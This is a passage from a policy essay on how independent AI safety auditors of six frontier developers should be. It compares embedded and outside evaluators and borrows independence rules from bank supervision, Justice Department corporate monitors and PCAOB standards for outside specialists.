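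An embedded team with access to the full records can also choose its own evidence, for example by drawing a random sample of blocked requests. An outsider who asks the developer for examples will probably get ones that favor the developer. The ability to choose evidence may matter more to an audit's accuracy than whether the developer or a charity pays the evaluator's travel costs.

The disadvantage is that evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to see problems as its staff do. They make friends there, depend on staff for explanations and may begin to think about working for the company. Bank supervisors have long worried about this. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, planned to move some of its examiners out of the largest banks' offices, partly to protect their objectivity. Those examiners worked for the government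 and had legal power over the banks, whereas an AI evaluator has neither of these protections and stays only as long as the developer allows.

It's also harder to separate checking from helping. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices that a filter misses questions in French and suggests a fix, which the developer adopts. The fix makes the model safer, and few people would want the evaluator to stay quiet until the final report. But if the same person later grades the filter, they will be judging their own suggestion. The practical answer is for the evaluator to report the weakness immediately, the developer's staff to design the repair, and a different evaluator to test it.

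Corporate monitors are a useful precedent. When the US Justice Department settles a criminal investigation of a company, it sometimes requires the company to pay an outside monitor to work with its staff and check that it is improving. Under guidance the department issued in 2008, the company promises not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitor's work ends. The department also receives reports and has a say in choosing the monitor. An embedded AI evaluator could accept the same one-year restriction, which would be a small burden on the developer and remove much of the evaluator's incentive to use an assessment to win a job there.

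The Accord has no equivalent to the Justice Department's role. If the company dislikes its embedded team's findings, it can end the arrangement without telling anyone why. A developer that wanted to show good faith could give its board committee the sole power to remove the team and promise to publish any removal and its date.

The case for deeper access is still stronger, at least for testing internal controls. An evaluator that stays outside may be free of social pressure but has to accept the developer's description of most of what it is supposed to check. Evaluators can manage the risks of familiarity by rotating staff every few months and having someone who has never worked in the developer's offices review the evidence and write the conclusions, but they can't make up for evidence they never saw. This argument depends on the evaluator being able to report what it found, so access is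 worth much less to the public if the agreement lets the developer remove any evidence it likes.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the people who can do the work

Many people who know the field worry more about incompetent audits than biased ones. Few organizations can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether its safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, and most of them learned how by working with developers. If strict independence rules excluded these organizations, the six companies might hire reputable firms that had no conflicts but didn't understand the technology. Those firms could check that a company had a signed policy, but they might miss a basic flaw in the tests.

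Four of the six companies have relied on Irregular's work. Under a rule like the EU's 12-month ban on related services, Irregular could probably not audit the cyber controls of any of those four, which would leave only Nvidia and SpaceX. SecureBio contributed to the design of several frontier models, so a ban on checking one's own work could rule it out as an auditor of some developers' biological controls. Two of the best-known specialists would therefore lose much of the market even without a revenue cap.

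Supporters of this view can also point out that readers can allow for a known conflict but not for a mistake nobody recognizes. If a report discloses that the developer provides 30 percent of the evaluator's revenue, a skeptical reader can ask for the raw results. If the auditor didn't know that a test was too easy, nothing in the report will alert that reader.

This is a good argument against some rules but not all. A ban on fees that depend on the result, a duty to disclose clients, and a one-year wait before an evaluator joins the developer would exclude almost nobody. A rule against auditing safeguards that one designed would keep some specialists off some audits, but those are the audits in which their judgment is least reliable. But the revenue cap and a broad ban on earlier testing work would remove most of the experts. The six companies could therefore adopt the other rules before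 the audits begin and phase in these two over several years.

The supply of auditors can also grow. Six of the richest companies in the world have just promised to buy audits, which gives universities, security firms and accounting firms a reason to hire people who can do them. If the companies signal now that independence will count from, say, 2029, some evaluators may choose to specialize in audits and stop selling developers other services. With no rules at all, an evaluator that turned down consulting work to stay independent would lose money and gain no advantage over its competitors.

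Financial auditors have another way to deal with scarce expertise. A firm auditing an oil company may need a geologist to estimate the reserves, and there may be few who have never worked for that company. PCAOB standards don't require an outside specialist hired by the auditor to meet the full independence rule. The auditor must assess the specialist's ties to the client and, if those ties threaten the specialist's objectivity, do more checking or find someone else. The audit firm remains responsible for the opinion.

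An AI audit could work the same way. A firm with no other business with Google could hire Irregular to attack Google's safeguards, disclose Irregular's earlier work for Google, and sign the report itself. The firm would choose which safeguards to test, receive the complete logs, and have a second specialist repeat a sample of the attacks. It would need a few technical staff of its own; otherwise it would have to accept whatever Irregular reported, and its independence from Google wouldn't improve the audit much.
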